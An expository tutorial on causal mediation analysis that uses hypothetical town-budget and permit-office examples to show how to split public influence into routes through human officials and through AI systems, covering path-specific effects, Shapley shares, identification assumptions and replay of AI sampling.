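# Separating human-routed from AI-routed influence with causal mediation and path-specific effects

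## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects, with a worked example

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for dividing a cause's effect among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives hiring as an example. A policymaker who wants to narrow a hiring gap between men and women needs to know how much of it comes from employers' prejudice and how much from differences in qualifications, because the two call for different and costly remedies.

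The same problem arises when people's wishes reach a public decision partly through other people and partly through AI systems. Suppose that the residents of a town come to want more spending on buses, and the next budget includes it. The residents may have persuaded councillors. The town may also use an AI system that recommends budget lines based on surveys and service requests, and its recommendation may have changed along with the surveys. The cause is the *preference change*, in which the residents' preference moves from its old value (0) to its new one (1). We want to know how much of the resulting change in the budget came through the councillors and how much through the AI system.

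### Graphs, equations and counterfactual outcomes

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In the simplest graph of the town, arrows run from the public preference P to the councillors' support H and the AI system's recommendation A, and from both H and A to the enactment of the bus spending, Y. H and A are *mediators*, which *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines as variables causally downstream of the action and upstream of the outcome.

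A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

- H = f_H(P, U_H)
- A = f_A(P, U_A)
- Y = f_Y(H, A, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the graph leaves out, such as a councillor's party loyalties, the random seed of the AI system or a late cut in a state grant. Once the U terms and P have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

*Setting* P to 1, written do(P = 1), means replacing the equation that normally determines P with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking at towns where residents already want more buses, because those towns may also have more commuters or more money, which could affect their budgets.

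The equations also define outcomes that never happened. H(1) is the position that the councillors would take under the new preference, with the same U_H, and A(0) is the recommendation that the AI system would produce under the old preference. Y(h, a) is the budget outcome when the councillors' support equals h and the recommendation equals a. Substituting H(1) for h and A(0) for a gives a nested counterfactual, Y(H(1), A(0)), which is the budget outcome if the councillors responded to the new preference and the AI system to the old one. A change in public opinion alone never produces this combination, but the model still gives it a definite outcome, and every definition of a mediated effect below depends on such outcomes.

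### Total, controlled and natural effects

Take one mediator M and let Y(p, m) be the outcome when the preference is p and the mediator is m. E stands for the average over the population, or over repeated runs of the same situation. Four quantities then describe the change from 0 to 1:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]
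- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The total effect includes changes through every route. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value in every case. The natural direct effect holds the mediator in each case at the value it would have had under the old preference. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator.

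"Direct" is relative to the chosen mediator, M. A direct effect includes every route that bypasses M, however many steps it has. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that an analyst can treat several mediators as one block, and the direct effect then includes only the routes that bypass all of them.

For most of the twentieth century these distinctions hardly mattered, because researchers worked with linear equations. If M = αP + U_M and Y = βP + γM + U_Y, the direct effect is β regardless of the value at which M is held, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. In nonlinear models the effect of P can depend on M, so subtracting or multiplying regression coefficients no longer measures any particular effect.

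*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the natural direct effect, which it called the "pure" direct effect, without assuming linearity. It also showed that randomising the cause alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl, this result discouraged researchers so much that nobody investigated natural effects for nine years. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the general definitions above, extended them to arbitrary sets of paths, and stated conditions under which the effects can be estimated from data.

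Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. If his aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If his aspirin is instead fixed at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive. A doctor can use the controlled effect to predict how the drug would work if everyone took a prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural effect is useful to a manufacturer who wants to know how much of the drug's benefit would remain if a new formula no longer caused the headaches that lead patients to take aspirin.

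A controlled *indirect* effect does not exist, because isolating the mediated route would require blocking the direct one, and there is no variable on the direct arrow to hold constant. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping the preference at its old value while setting the mediator to the value it would take under the new preference.

These quantities correspond to decisions that organisations make. In Pearl's example, a firm that considers concealing a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. If the firm considers bluffing instead, so that the competitor reacts to a decision the firm has not carried out, it needs the natural indirect effect. A town could face a similar choice about whether to give its AI system this year's survey results or have it keep using last year's.

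### Path-specific effects

With more than one mediator, dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts is too coarse. A *path-specific effect* is the effect that travels along a chosen set of causal paths while every other path carries the old preference. Pearl defines it by changing each equation so that inputs arriving by an arrow on the chosen paths respond to the new preference, and all other inputs take the values they would have had under the old one. The effect is the outcome of the changed equations minus the outcome under the old preference.

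So the operation acts on arrows without fixing the variables' values. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) likewise describes the natural direct effect as the effect of the cause with the arrow into the mediator deactivated.

Switching arrows is necessary when one mediator affects another. Suppose that councillors read the AI system's recommendation before they vote, which adds an arrow from A to H. To find the effect along P → A → H → Y, we cannot hold A or H constant, because both must change for influence to travel along the path. Instead, we give the councillors the recommendation based on the new preference, but keep their own contact with the public at the old preference and the recommendation that feeds directly into the budget at its old value. In symbols, if H(p, a) is the councillors' position given preference p and recommendation a, the outcome is Y(H(0, A(1)), A(0)).

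For now, leave that extra arrow out. The two path-specific effects in the simple graph are then

- through the councillors: E[Y(H(1), A(0))] − E[Y(H(0), A(0))]
- through the AI system: E[Y(H(0), A(1))] − E[Y(H(0), A(0))]

The effect through the councillors is *human-routed influence*, the part of a preference's effect that reaches the outcome through human decisions without passing through an AI system. The effect through A is *AI-routed influence*. Since P reaches Y only through H and A, the human-routed effect equals both the natural direct effect with A as the mediator and the natural indirect effect with H as the mediator.

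### The bus budget

Let each variable be 0 or 1; the figures that follow are hypothetical. The councillors support more bus spending with probability 0.3 under the old preference and 0.7 under the new one. The AI system recommends the spending with probability 0.2 under the old preference and 0.9 under the new one, so it responds more strongly than the councillors do. Given P, the two respond independently. The probability of enactment is 0.05 if neither is in favour, 0.25 if only the councillors are, 0.45 if only the AI system is, and 0.95 if both are.

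Under the old preference, the chance that neither is in favour is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chances for councillors only, AI only and both are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. Expected enactment is therefore

0.56 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.208.

Under the new preference the four chances are 0.03, 0.07, 0.27 and 0.63, and the same sum gives 0.739. The total effect is 0.739 − 0.208 = 0.531.

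For the path-specific effects, let only one route carry the new preference.

| Preference reaching the councillors | Preference reaching the AI system | Chance that H = 1 | Chance that A = 1 | Expected enactment | Change from 0.208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.208 | – |
| new | old | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.312 | 0.104 |
| old | new | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.551 | 0.343 |
| new | new | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.739 | 0.531 |

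Switching only the human route adds 0.104, and switching only the AI route adds 0.343. These sum to 0.447, which is 0.084 less than the total.

The missing 0.084 comes from how the two kinds of support combine. The councillors' support alone raises the chance of enactment by 0.20, and the AI system's alone raises it by 0.40. With both, the chance is 0.95, which is 0.30 higher than the 0.65 it would be if the two effects simply added up. The preference change raises the councillors' chance of support by 0.4 and the AI system's by 0.7, so the combination contributes 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084. This part of the effect occurs only when the preference change acts through both routes.

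The controlled direct effects also show the dependence. With the AI system's recommendation fixed at "no", the preference change raises the probability of enactment through the councillors by 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. With the recommendation fixed at "yes", the increase is 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, two and a half times as large. Pearl shows that in simple models without confounding, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's distribution under the old preference. Here the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.104, as in the table.

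The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed giving the interaction a place of its own. His decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* restates in counterfactual form, has four parts. With A as the mediator and "no recommendation" as the reference level, they come out as follows for the town:

- controlled direct effect, with the recommendation fixed at "no": 0.080
- reference interaction, the extra effect of the councillors' route due to recommendations that the AI system would have made under the old preference anyway: 0.024
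- mediated interaction, which needs both the change in the mediator and the effect around it: 0.084
- pure indirect effect, through the AI system alone: 0.343

They sum to 0.531. The 0.084 stays the same if H is treated as the mediator instead, although the other three numbers change. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) say that statistical work often treats mediated interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry important clinical information. In the town, about 16% of the effect of public opinion exists only because the councillors and the AI system respond together.

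### Why there is no single human share

The example has at least two different values for the percentage of the public's influence that went through humans.

If we switch the human route first, while the AI system still responds to the old preference, the councillors contribute 0.104, or 19.6% of the total effect of 0.531, and the AI route contributes the remaining 80.4%. If we switch the AI system first, it contributes 0.343, and switching the councillors afterwards raises expected enactment from 0.551 to 0.739, a gain of 0.188, or 35.4% of the total. The shares differ only because the 0.084 of interaction is assigned to whichever route we switch last.

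Pearl gives an example with a wider gap. A training programme raises the pass rate on an exam by 46 percentage points and gets students to do more homework. If students did the extra homework without the programme, the pass rate would rise by 3.5 points, which he puts at 7% of the effect. But if the programme could not affect homework, the gain would shrink to 32 points, so by this measure 30.4% of the effect depends on homework. Pearl interprets the 7% as the share that mediation suffices to *explain* and the 30.4% as the share *owed* to it. The two shares are equal when there is no interaction, as in linear models.

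Likewise, in the town, enactment would have risen by 0.104 if only the councillors had noticed the change in public opinion. If everyone but the councillors had responded, the rise would have been 0.188 smaller than the full 0.531. The right figure for what the councillors could achieve without the AI system's response is 0.104, and 0.188 is what the town would lose if the councillors stopped listening.

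Authors disagree about which of the two should be called the "indirect effect". *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines it as E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))], where a is the new value of the cause and a′ the old one, so the cause is already at its new value when the mediator changes. For the bus budget, with the AI system as mediator, this definition gives 0.427 and Pearl's gives 0.343. Conveniently, the 2019 definition makes the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. Pearl objects that the indirect effect then no longer describes the same change as the direct effect, from the old value to the new, which makes the two hard to compare. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) keeps both versions for path-specific effects and pairs a "pure" effect along the chosen paths with a "total" effect along the rest, so that the two add up to the overall effect. Either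 practice is fine if authors say which one they used, because readers can't tell from a statement such as "65% of the effect went through the AI".

The opposite interaction occurs when each route can partly substitute for the other. If the town's rules instead make support from either the councillors or the AI system nearly enough, the chance of enactment might be 0.05 with neither, 0.80 with one and 0.95 with both. The total effect is then 0.483. The human route alone adds 0.252 and the AI route alone adds 0.399, which together exceed the total. The human share is 52.2% if we change the human route first and 17.4% if we change it last.

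At the opposite extreme, each route may have no effect on its own. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not. A town has the same structure if enactment requires both approvals and both follow public opinion exactly, so the public's influence can't be attributed to either approval alone.

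### Averaging the orders with the Shapley value

If a single share is needed all the same, someone has to pick a rule for dividing the interaction. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Go through every order in which the routes could switch, record what each route adds at its turn, and take the average. In a formula, route j receives

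φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of routes, S runs over all sets of routes that do not contain j, and v(S) is the effect when exactly the routes in S carry the new preference.

For two routes, this is the average of a route's effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added last. The councillors' share is (0.104 + 0.188) / 2 = 0.146, or 27.5% of the total effect. The AI system's share is (0.343 + 0.427) / 2 = 0.385, or 72.5%. Each share equals the route's effect alone plus half of the 0.084 interaction.

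*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule, the Shapley value, to divide the effect of an action among the decision-makers who respond to it. The paper restates H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must sum to the whole effect, a participant who contributes nothing must get zero, and participants who contribute equally must get equal scores. A participant's score must also depend only on what the participant adds to the various combinations of others, and must not fall when those additions grow. In the paper's simulation of a clinician and an AI treating patients with sepsis, the sum of the effect through the clinician alone and the effect through the AI alone differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%.

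The four conditions are reasonable, but a reader who accepts them may still not find 0.146 very useful, because no policy changes enactment by that amount. A town that wants to know what happens if it feeds its AI system last year's surveys should use 0.427, the amount by which enactment would fall.

The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the routes. In the town where both approvals are necessary and both follow public opinion, each route gets one half. If we instead describe the AI system as two modules that must each approve, there are three necessary routes, and the councillors' share drops to one third even though the residents and councillors behave as before. Anyone who reports a Shapley share should therefore say what they counted as a route. In a dispute over how much influence people still have, the side that draws the diagram can change the answer somewhat by choosing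 how to divide the routes.

### Influence that an AI carries and influence that it has

AI-routed influence is an effect of *people's preferences*. It is how much the budget moves when those preferences change and only the AI system passes the change on. The *AI's own influence* is the effect of changing the AI system, for example through a software update, a different vendor or a new instruction in its prompt, while people's preferences stay the same.

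The two are easy to confuse because they can produce identical figures. Suppose the vendor ships an update that makes the system recommend bus spending with probability 0.9 whatever residents want, while public opinion stays at its old value. Expected enactment rises from 0.208 to 0.551. This gain of 0.343 equals the AI-routed influence in the table above, but residents' wishes did not cause it. If the public later changes its mind, the system's chance of recommending bus spending stays at 0.9. Enactment then rises from 0.551 to 0.739, and the whole gain of 0.188 is human-routed.

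An observer who has only the budget and the AI system's recommendations before and after could not tell the two histories apart. Separating them requires knowing how the system would have responded to a different preference, and how a different system would have responded to the same one. A large influence of one kind also does not imply a large influence of the other. The updated system transmits no public preference, yet it has changed the budget substantially. Even where a system does transmit what people want, whether that influence should count as theirs is an open question. It is one of the points at issue in the gradual disempowerment argument, which claims that people could gradually lose control of institutions as AI systems take over the work inside them.

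*Mixed routes* pass through both an AI system and a human decision-maker, and both kinds of influence can take them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that suggests a treatment to a clinician, who can override it. A different suggestion might have led to a better outcome only because the clinician would have responded differently, even though the suggested treatment was no better for the patient. The cause in this example is a change in the AI's action, and part of its effect runs through the clinician.

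For preference effects, suppose the graph again includes the arrow from the AI system's recommendation to the councillors, with everything else unchanged. Under the old preference, the councillors support the spending with a chance of 0.25 when the AI system does not recommend it and 0.50 when it does. Under the new preference, the chances are 0.52 and 0.72. Averaged over the recommendations, the councillors' support still goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so a record of their votes would look much as it did in the simple graph. The total effect, 0.524, is also close to its earlier value. But if only the public's direct contact with the councillors carries the new preference, expected enactment rises by 0.065 instead of 0.104. Counting that route first, the human-routed share falls from 19.6% to 12.4%, because some of the councillors' apparent response to voters was a response to the AI system's recommendation.

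The total effect through the AI system is 0.420 when the direct contact stays at the old preference. Part of this effect runs straight from the recommendation to the budget, and part runs through the councillors. Separating the two parts would require the recommendation to take its value under the new preference along one arrow and its value under the old preference along the other. A variable in that position is called a *recanting witness*, and data on towns, preferences and budgets alone cannot separate the two parts, no matter how much is collected.

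## What must hold before the routes can be estimated

The bus budget was a hypothetical case with every probability known. A researcher studying a real town has records of what residents wanted, what the AI system recommended, how councillors voted and what the budget contained, and must use them to estimate quantities such as E[Y(1, M(0))]. This is the average outcome when the preference is new but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under the old preference. No record of that outcome exists, because no town has ever been in that situation.

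Data *identify* an effect if, together with the stated assumptions, they leave only one value for it. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' formulation, any two causal models that share a graph and produce the same observed data must also give the same value for the effect. If two such models give different values, more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

### The mediation formula

Pearl's *mediation formula* replaces the unseen average with quantities that researchers can compute. Let X stand for background facts from before the preference change, such as a town's size and finances. Then

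E[Y(p, M(p′))] = Σ_x Σ_m E[Y | P = p, M = m, X = x] × Pr(M = m | P = p′, X = x) × Pr(X = x).

To use it, take towns with the same background and preference p, and find their average outcome at each value of the mediator. Weight these averages by how often the mediator takes each value in similar towns with preference p′. Then average over the different kinds of town. If there are no background facts to allow for, the natural effects become

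- NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | P = 1, m) − E(Y | P = 0, m)] × Pr(m | P = 0)
- NIE = Σ_m E(Y | P = 0, m) × [Pr(m | P = 1) − Pr(m | P = 0)]

For the bus budget, with the AI system as mediator, the second line gives (0.60 − 0.11) × 0.7 = 0.343, the same result as switching the paths one at a time.

The formula is correct only under four assumptions, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists. Among towns with the same background facts:

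- nothing unrecorded affects both the preference and the outcome
- nothing unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome
- nothing unrecorded affects both the preference and the mediator
- Y(p, m) is independent of M(p′), even when p and p′ differ

Together, the three assumptions about unrecorded causes mean that chance decided both the preference and the mediator among similar towns. The last assumption, *cross-world independence*, involves Y(1, m), which describes a town with the new preference, and M(0), which describes the same town with the old one. No experiment on different groups of towns can observe the two together. Pearl traced the difficulty to the need to test the same people twice to measure a natural direct effect. In his aspirin example, researchers can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating that patient, who is then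 no longer untreated.

Pearl also showed that cross-world independence holds if the U terms in the structural equations are independent of one another. A researcher can therefore defend the assumption by defending a causal graph with no missing common causes. That may be hard for a town, where a treasury surplus, for example, could make the AI system more likely to recommend bus spending and the council more likely to enact it.

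The outcome Y(p, m) must also be well defined. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) discusses mediators that nobody can set to a chosen value, for which such outcomes are not clearly defined. A councillor's private conviction is one such mediator, whereas an AI system's recommendation is easier to set because a technician can overwrite it before anyone reads it.

### Why randomising the preference is not enough

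Suppose researchers could randomise the preference change, say by choosing at random which towns get a campaign that reliably wins residents over to better buses. Nothing unrecorded could then affect both the preference and the budget, or both the preference and the AI system's recommendation. But the treasury surplus could still affect both the recommendation and the budget, and the researchers would then attribute some of the surplus's effect to the AI system.

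*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) calls this requirement *sequential ignorability*. Among people with the same background, the treatment must be independent of all potential mediators and outcomes, and among those who also received the same treatment, the mediator must be as good as random.

One example is JOBS II, a field experiment on 1,801 unemployed workers. The experimenters randomly assigned some workers to workshops on job-search skills and sent the others a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to reduce depression by making people more confident in their ability to look for work. Random assignment guarantees the condition on the treatment, but it doesn't guarantee the condition on the mediator, confidence, because nobody assigned confidence at random. Workers who gained confidence may have differed from the rest in ways that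 also protected them from depression. Researchers can't test the condition on the mediator with the observed data or know whether they have recorded enough background facts to satisfy it.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, considered a randomised experiment without that condition, in which the mediator and the outcome each take two values. They derived the full range of average indirect effects compatible with the data. The range always includes zero, so randomising the treatment alone can't even show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

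The indirect effect of the preference on the budget, through the AI system's recommendation, cannot be determined from two separate average effects. This holds even if one experiment measures the effect of the preference on the recommendation and another measures the effect of the recommendation on the budget. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives an example in which both of these average effects are +0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.2.

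The same figures can arise among towns. Suppose that in 20% of them, the preference change turns the recommendation from no to yes, but the councillors distrust the system so much that they drop any project it recommends. In another 40%, a recommendation would secure the spending, but the system gives the same answer under both preferences. In the remaining 40%, the preference doesn't affect the recommendation, and the recommendation doesn't affect the spending. On average, the preference raises recommendations by 0.2, and a recommendation raises enactment by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. But the preference affects the budget through the AI system only in the towns where a recommendation stops the project, so the indirect effect is −0.2.

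A *parallel design* combines the two experiments more carefully. Researchers split the sample at random, then randomise only the treatment in one half and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. The half with both randomised gives the direct effect at each fixed value of the mediator, and they subtract the average of these from the total effect to get the indirect effect. This works only if treatment and mediator do not interact in any unit. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto construct a population in which the interactions cancel out on average, and the method still gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. The bus budget would also fail the condition, because the councillors' support counts for more when the AI system agrees with them.

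A *crossover design* puts each unit through both conditions. Researchers let a town respond to one preference and record the AI system's recommendation and the budget. Then they switch the preference but hold the recommendation at its recorded value. For towns that began with the old preference, the second budget is the missing outcome Y(1, M(0)).

Crossover designs allow interactions, but the first round must not affect responses in the second, and councillors will probably remember last year's debate. As a partial check for this carry-over, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto suggest not manipulating the mediator for a random subgroup in the second round. If these units respond like the ones that faced the same condition in the first round, carry-over is probably small. Holding the mediator in place must also have no effect of its own. If councillors learn that researchers supplied the recommendation,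 they may give it less weight.

### Officials who read the AI's proposal

Some effects cannot be identified from data even without confounding. Pearl pointed out in 2001 that the effect along a path such as P → A → H → Y is one of them, and left readers to find a general rule. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl gave the rule in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

A path-specific effect is defined by the paths chosen to carry the new preference. A variable W is a *recanting witness* if a chosen path runs from the preference through W to the outcome, and an unchosen path follows the same route to W and then separates from it. W would then need two values at once, one for each path, like the recommendation that the councillors read. The name compares W to a witness who tells two people different stories. In a model without confounding, the data identify the effect along the chosen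 paths exactly when there is no recanting witness.

Now take an official who reads an AI system's proposal before making a decision. The preference can reach the outcome along P → H → Y, P → A → Y and P → A → H → Y. The two paths through A separate only after A. If they both carry the new preference, or both carry the old one, A has a single value and causes no trouble. The data therefore let us divide the effect by who first received the preference, the official or the AI. When only the AI received it, the expected outcome is

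E[Y(H(0, A(1)), A(1))] = Σ_a Σ_h E[Y | h, a] × Pr(h | P = 0, a) × Pr(a | P = 1),

and ordinary records supply every term on the right. They do not let us separate the AI's influence straight on the outcome from its influence through the official, because A is a recanting witness for that split.

Imai, Keele and Tingley also note that researchers can't simply adjust for a confounder that the treatment has affected, even if they have observed it. If the official is the mediator of interest, the AI's proposal is such a confounder, because the preference affects the proposal, which then affects both the official and the outcome.

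A hypothetical permit office shows how much this leaves open. An AI system assesses each application, an official copies whatever proposal they see, and the applicant gets a permit only if both approve. The AI approves 40% of cases under the old public preference and 60% under the new one. Because the official always agrees with the AI, the share of applicants who get permits also rises from 40% to 60%, a total effect of 0.2.

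The effect along P → A → Y alone is the change in the permit rate when the AI's direct input to the decision follows the new preference but the official still sees the proposal based on the old one. In this setup, an applicant gets a permit only if the AI would approve the case under both preferences. The records don't show how many cases meet that condition, because the AI assessed each case under only one preference. If the AI would still approve every case it approved before, 40% of applicants get permits and the effect is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. If it would reject all of those cases, no one gets a permit and the effect is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. The records are consistent with any value from −0.40 to 0.

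The effect along P → A → Y can't be positive, although the total effect is +0.2, because changing one of the two required approvals can only break existing agreements. This difficulty would disappear if each approval raised the chance of a permit by 0.5 regardless of the other. The effect would then be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, however much the approvals overlapped.

Shared documents can cause the same problem. If both the AI and the official read this year's survey of residents, and the survey reflects public opinion with some error, the survey is a recanting witness for the split between human-routed and AI-routed influence. An analyst can avoid this by treating the survey result as the cause, so that the paths separate at the cause.

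### Replay

An AI mediator can be replayed, which is rarely possible with a human one. *Replay* means running the same AI system again on the same case, with its randomness fixed, under a different preference. This gives both A(0) and A(1) for that case. Replay is a crossover experiment on the AI alone, and the first run does not affect the second if the operator restores the system to its earlier state. Ge and colleagues note that counterfactual outcomes can in theory be calculated in environments with known models, such as the one in which the Go program AlphaGo plays.

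Suppose that replay in the permit office gives these results:

| AI's decision under the old preference | AI's decision under the new preference | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 30% |
| approve | reject | 10% |
| reject | approve | 30% |
| reject | reject | 30% |

The approval rates are still 40% and 60%, but now we know the overlap. The effect along P → A → Y is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.1. The effect through the official alone is also −0.1. Changing both together contributes another 0.4, which brings the total effect to 0.2.

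Fixing a language model's randomness requires controlling how it draws each token (a word or part of a word). The model writes one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible token and then drawing one. A *Gumbel-max* model represents this draw by adding a random number g_i to the logarithm of each token's probability, log p_i, and picking the token with the largest sum. The numbers g_i come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which ensures that each token is selected with exactly its intended probability. Since all the randomness is in these numbers, a researcher can save them, change the preference stated in the prompt and generate the text again with the same numbers. Any difference between the two texts then comes from the change in the prompt.

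However, other ways of drawing can have the same probabilities and give different answers. Suppose each permit decision is one random draw, and every applicant's approval probability is 0.4 under the old preference and 0.6 under the new one. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves the permit if the number is below the approval probability. If both runs use the same number, the program approves every case under the new preference that it approved under the old one, so the overlap is 40% and the effect along P → A → Y is 0. A Gumbel-max draw between the two options gives the same result. If the second run uses fresh random numbers, the overlap is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and the effect is −0.16.

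A researcher has to replay the sampling procedure that the system actually used. Replacing it with a Gumbel-max model adds an assumption that can't be tested with approval rates. Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on another such assumption, noise monotonicity, which means that a variable's value never falls as its random term rises.

Good logs also help with the assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. If an operator records everything the AI system read, two cases with identical inputs can get different recommendations only through the system's random numbers, which have no other connection to the outcome. But sequential ignorability also requires that every value of the mediator have some chance of occurring in each group. A system without randomness violates this requirement because it always gives identical cases the same recommendation. To study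 such a system, researchers would have to plant altered recommendations.

Replay can fail for several reasons. The vendor may have updated the model and withdrawn the old version. Comparing this year's model under the new preference with last year's under the old one would then mix the effect of the preference with the AI's own influence. The vendor or operator may keep part of the prompt secret, or the system may have read web pages that have since changed. Even with identical inputs and seeds, parallel hardware can add numbers in a slightly different order, which occasionally changes a token.

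People who react to the AI pose a deeper problem, because rerunning the AI does not reproduce their reactions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to the algorithm over time. They distinguish an *immediate effect*, the effect of getting assistance for the first time, from a *habituation effect*, the further change from having had it all along. An official might copy proposals because she has learned over years that the system keeps up with public opinion. If the system had been stuck on the old preference all that time, she might have stopped reading it. Showing her one replayed proposal today measures only how she responds at her current level of trust.

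Wang and Baiocchi also describe *silent deployment*, in which an algorithm runs in the background and staff record its recommendations without showing them to the decision-maker. A town could run a second copy of its AI system silently, with last year's survey as input, and collect both copies' proposals for every case as it arises. This avoids the problem of withdrawn models, but it doesn't show how officials and applicants would have behaved if the silent copy had been the one in use.

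### Interventional and separable effects

If cross-world independence is too strong, one can change the definition of the effect. An *interventional effect* does not use the value that the mediator would have had in the same town. It uses a value drawn at random from the mediator's distribution under a given preference among similar towns. With G(p) for such a draw, the interventional indirect effect is

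E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that without cross-world independence, the natural effects can be redefined while keeping the same formulas. *Joint Adaptive Penalty for Unbalanced Mediation Pathways* (2025) says that interventional indirect effects generally require weaker identifying conditions than natural ones. It also says that when several mediators act side by side, the two kinds of effect have the same analytical form under suitable assumptions. In simple cases, they may therefore have the same value but different meanings.

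The interventional and path-specific effects also differ in the permit office. If the official approves at random at the old rate of 40%, regardless of the AI's proposal, then raising the AI's approval rate from 40% to 60% raises joint approval from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The interventional direct effect, here the AI's direct influence on the outcome, is therefore +0.08, whereas the path-specific effect can't be above zero. The +0.08 is correct for an office where officials approve at random, but even its 16% baseline is artificial. Under the old preference 40% of applicants got permits, and the random draws lower that to 16% by removing the agreement between the official and the AI.

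Caleb Miles raised a more basic objection in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomised Interventional Indirect Effects* (2023), which is that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even if the mediator transmits no effect for anyone. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of town. In one, the AI system recommends bus spending exactly when residents want it, but the council ignores the system. In the other, the council enacts the spending exactly when the system recommends it, but the system never does, whatever residents want. Residents' preferences don't affect the budget through the AI in either kind of town, yet the interventional indirect effect across all the towns is non-zero.

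If each town receives a recommendation drawn at random from all the towns, half of the draws under the new preference are "yes", and these lead to enactment in the towns with obedient councils. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would be zero if the researcher could tell the two kinds of town apart and drew separately for each. The 0.25 may be the right number for someone who wants to know what would happen if towns exchanged their AI systems' recommendations, but it is a false positive for someone asking whether residents' wishes affected enactment through the AI.

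*Separable effects* keep closer to that question. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed splitting the cause into components that someone could change one at a time. In their smoking example, if nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke acts by other routes, a nicotine-free cigarette would show how much of the harm does not depend on nicotine. The direct effect is then the result of an experiment that someone could run, and defining it does not require combining two incompatible worlds.

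Public preferences often reach the AI system and the councillors separately. The system receives a survey file, while councillors receive letters and meet residents. A town could give the system last year's file while the councillors hear this year's complaints. Even if the town has never done this, researchers can estimate the resulting budget from ordinary records, provided that the file affects the budget only through the AI system, the letters and meetings affect it only through the councillors, and the assumptions about confounding hold. The first condition fails if a councillor reads the survey.

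Splitting the preference doesn't help in the permit office, because the preference enters the AI once and the paths separate afterwards. The office could instead split the AI's output by filing the proposal based on the new preference with the application and showing the official the proposal based on the old one. With the replay results above, 30% of applicants would get a permit and the effect would be −0.1, as before. The experiment requires both proposals for every case, so it depends on replay or a silent second copy, and it also requires that officials don't notice the mismatch.

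### Sensitivity analysis and "percent mediated"

When researchers can't ensure that an assumption holds, they can use a *sensitivity analysis* to find how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proposed one for linear models in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. If an unrecorded variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, the error terms in their two equations will be correlated. They calculate the indirect effect for each possible value of this correlation, ρ, which is zero under sequential ignorability.

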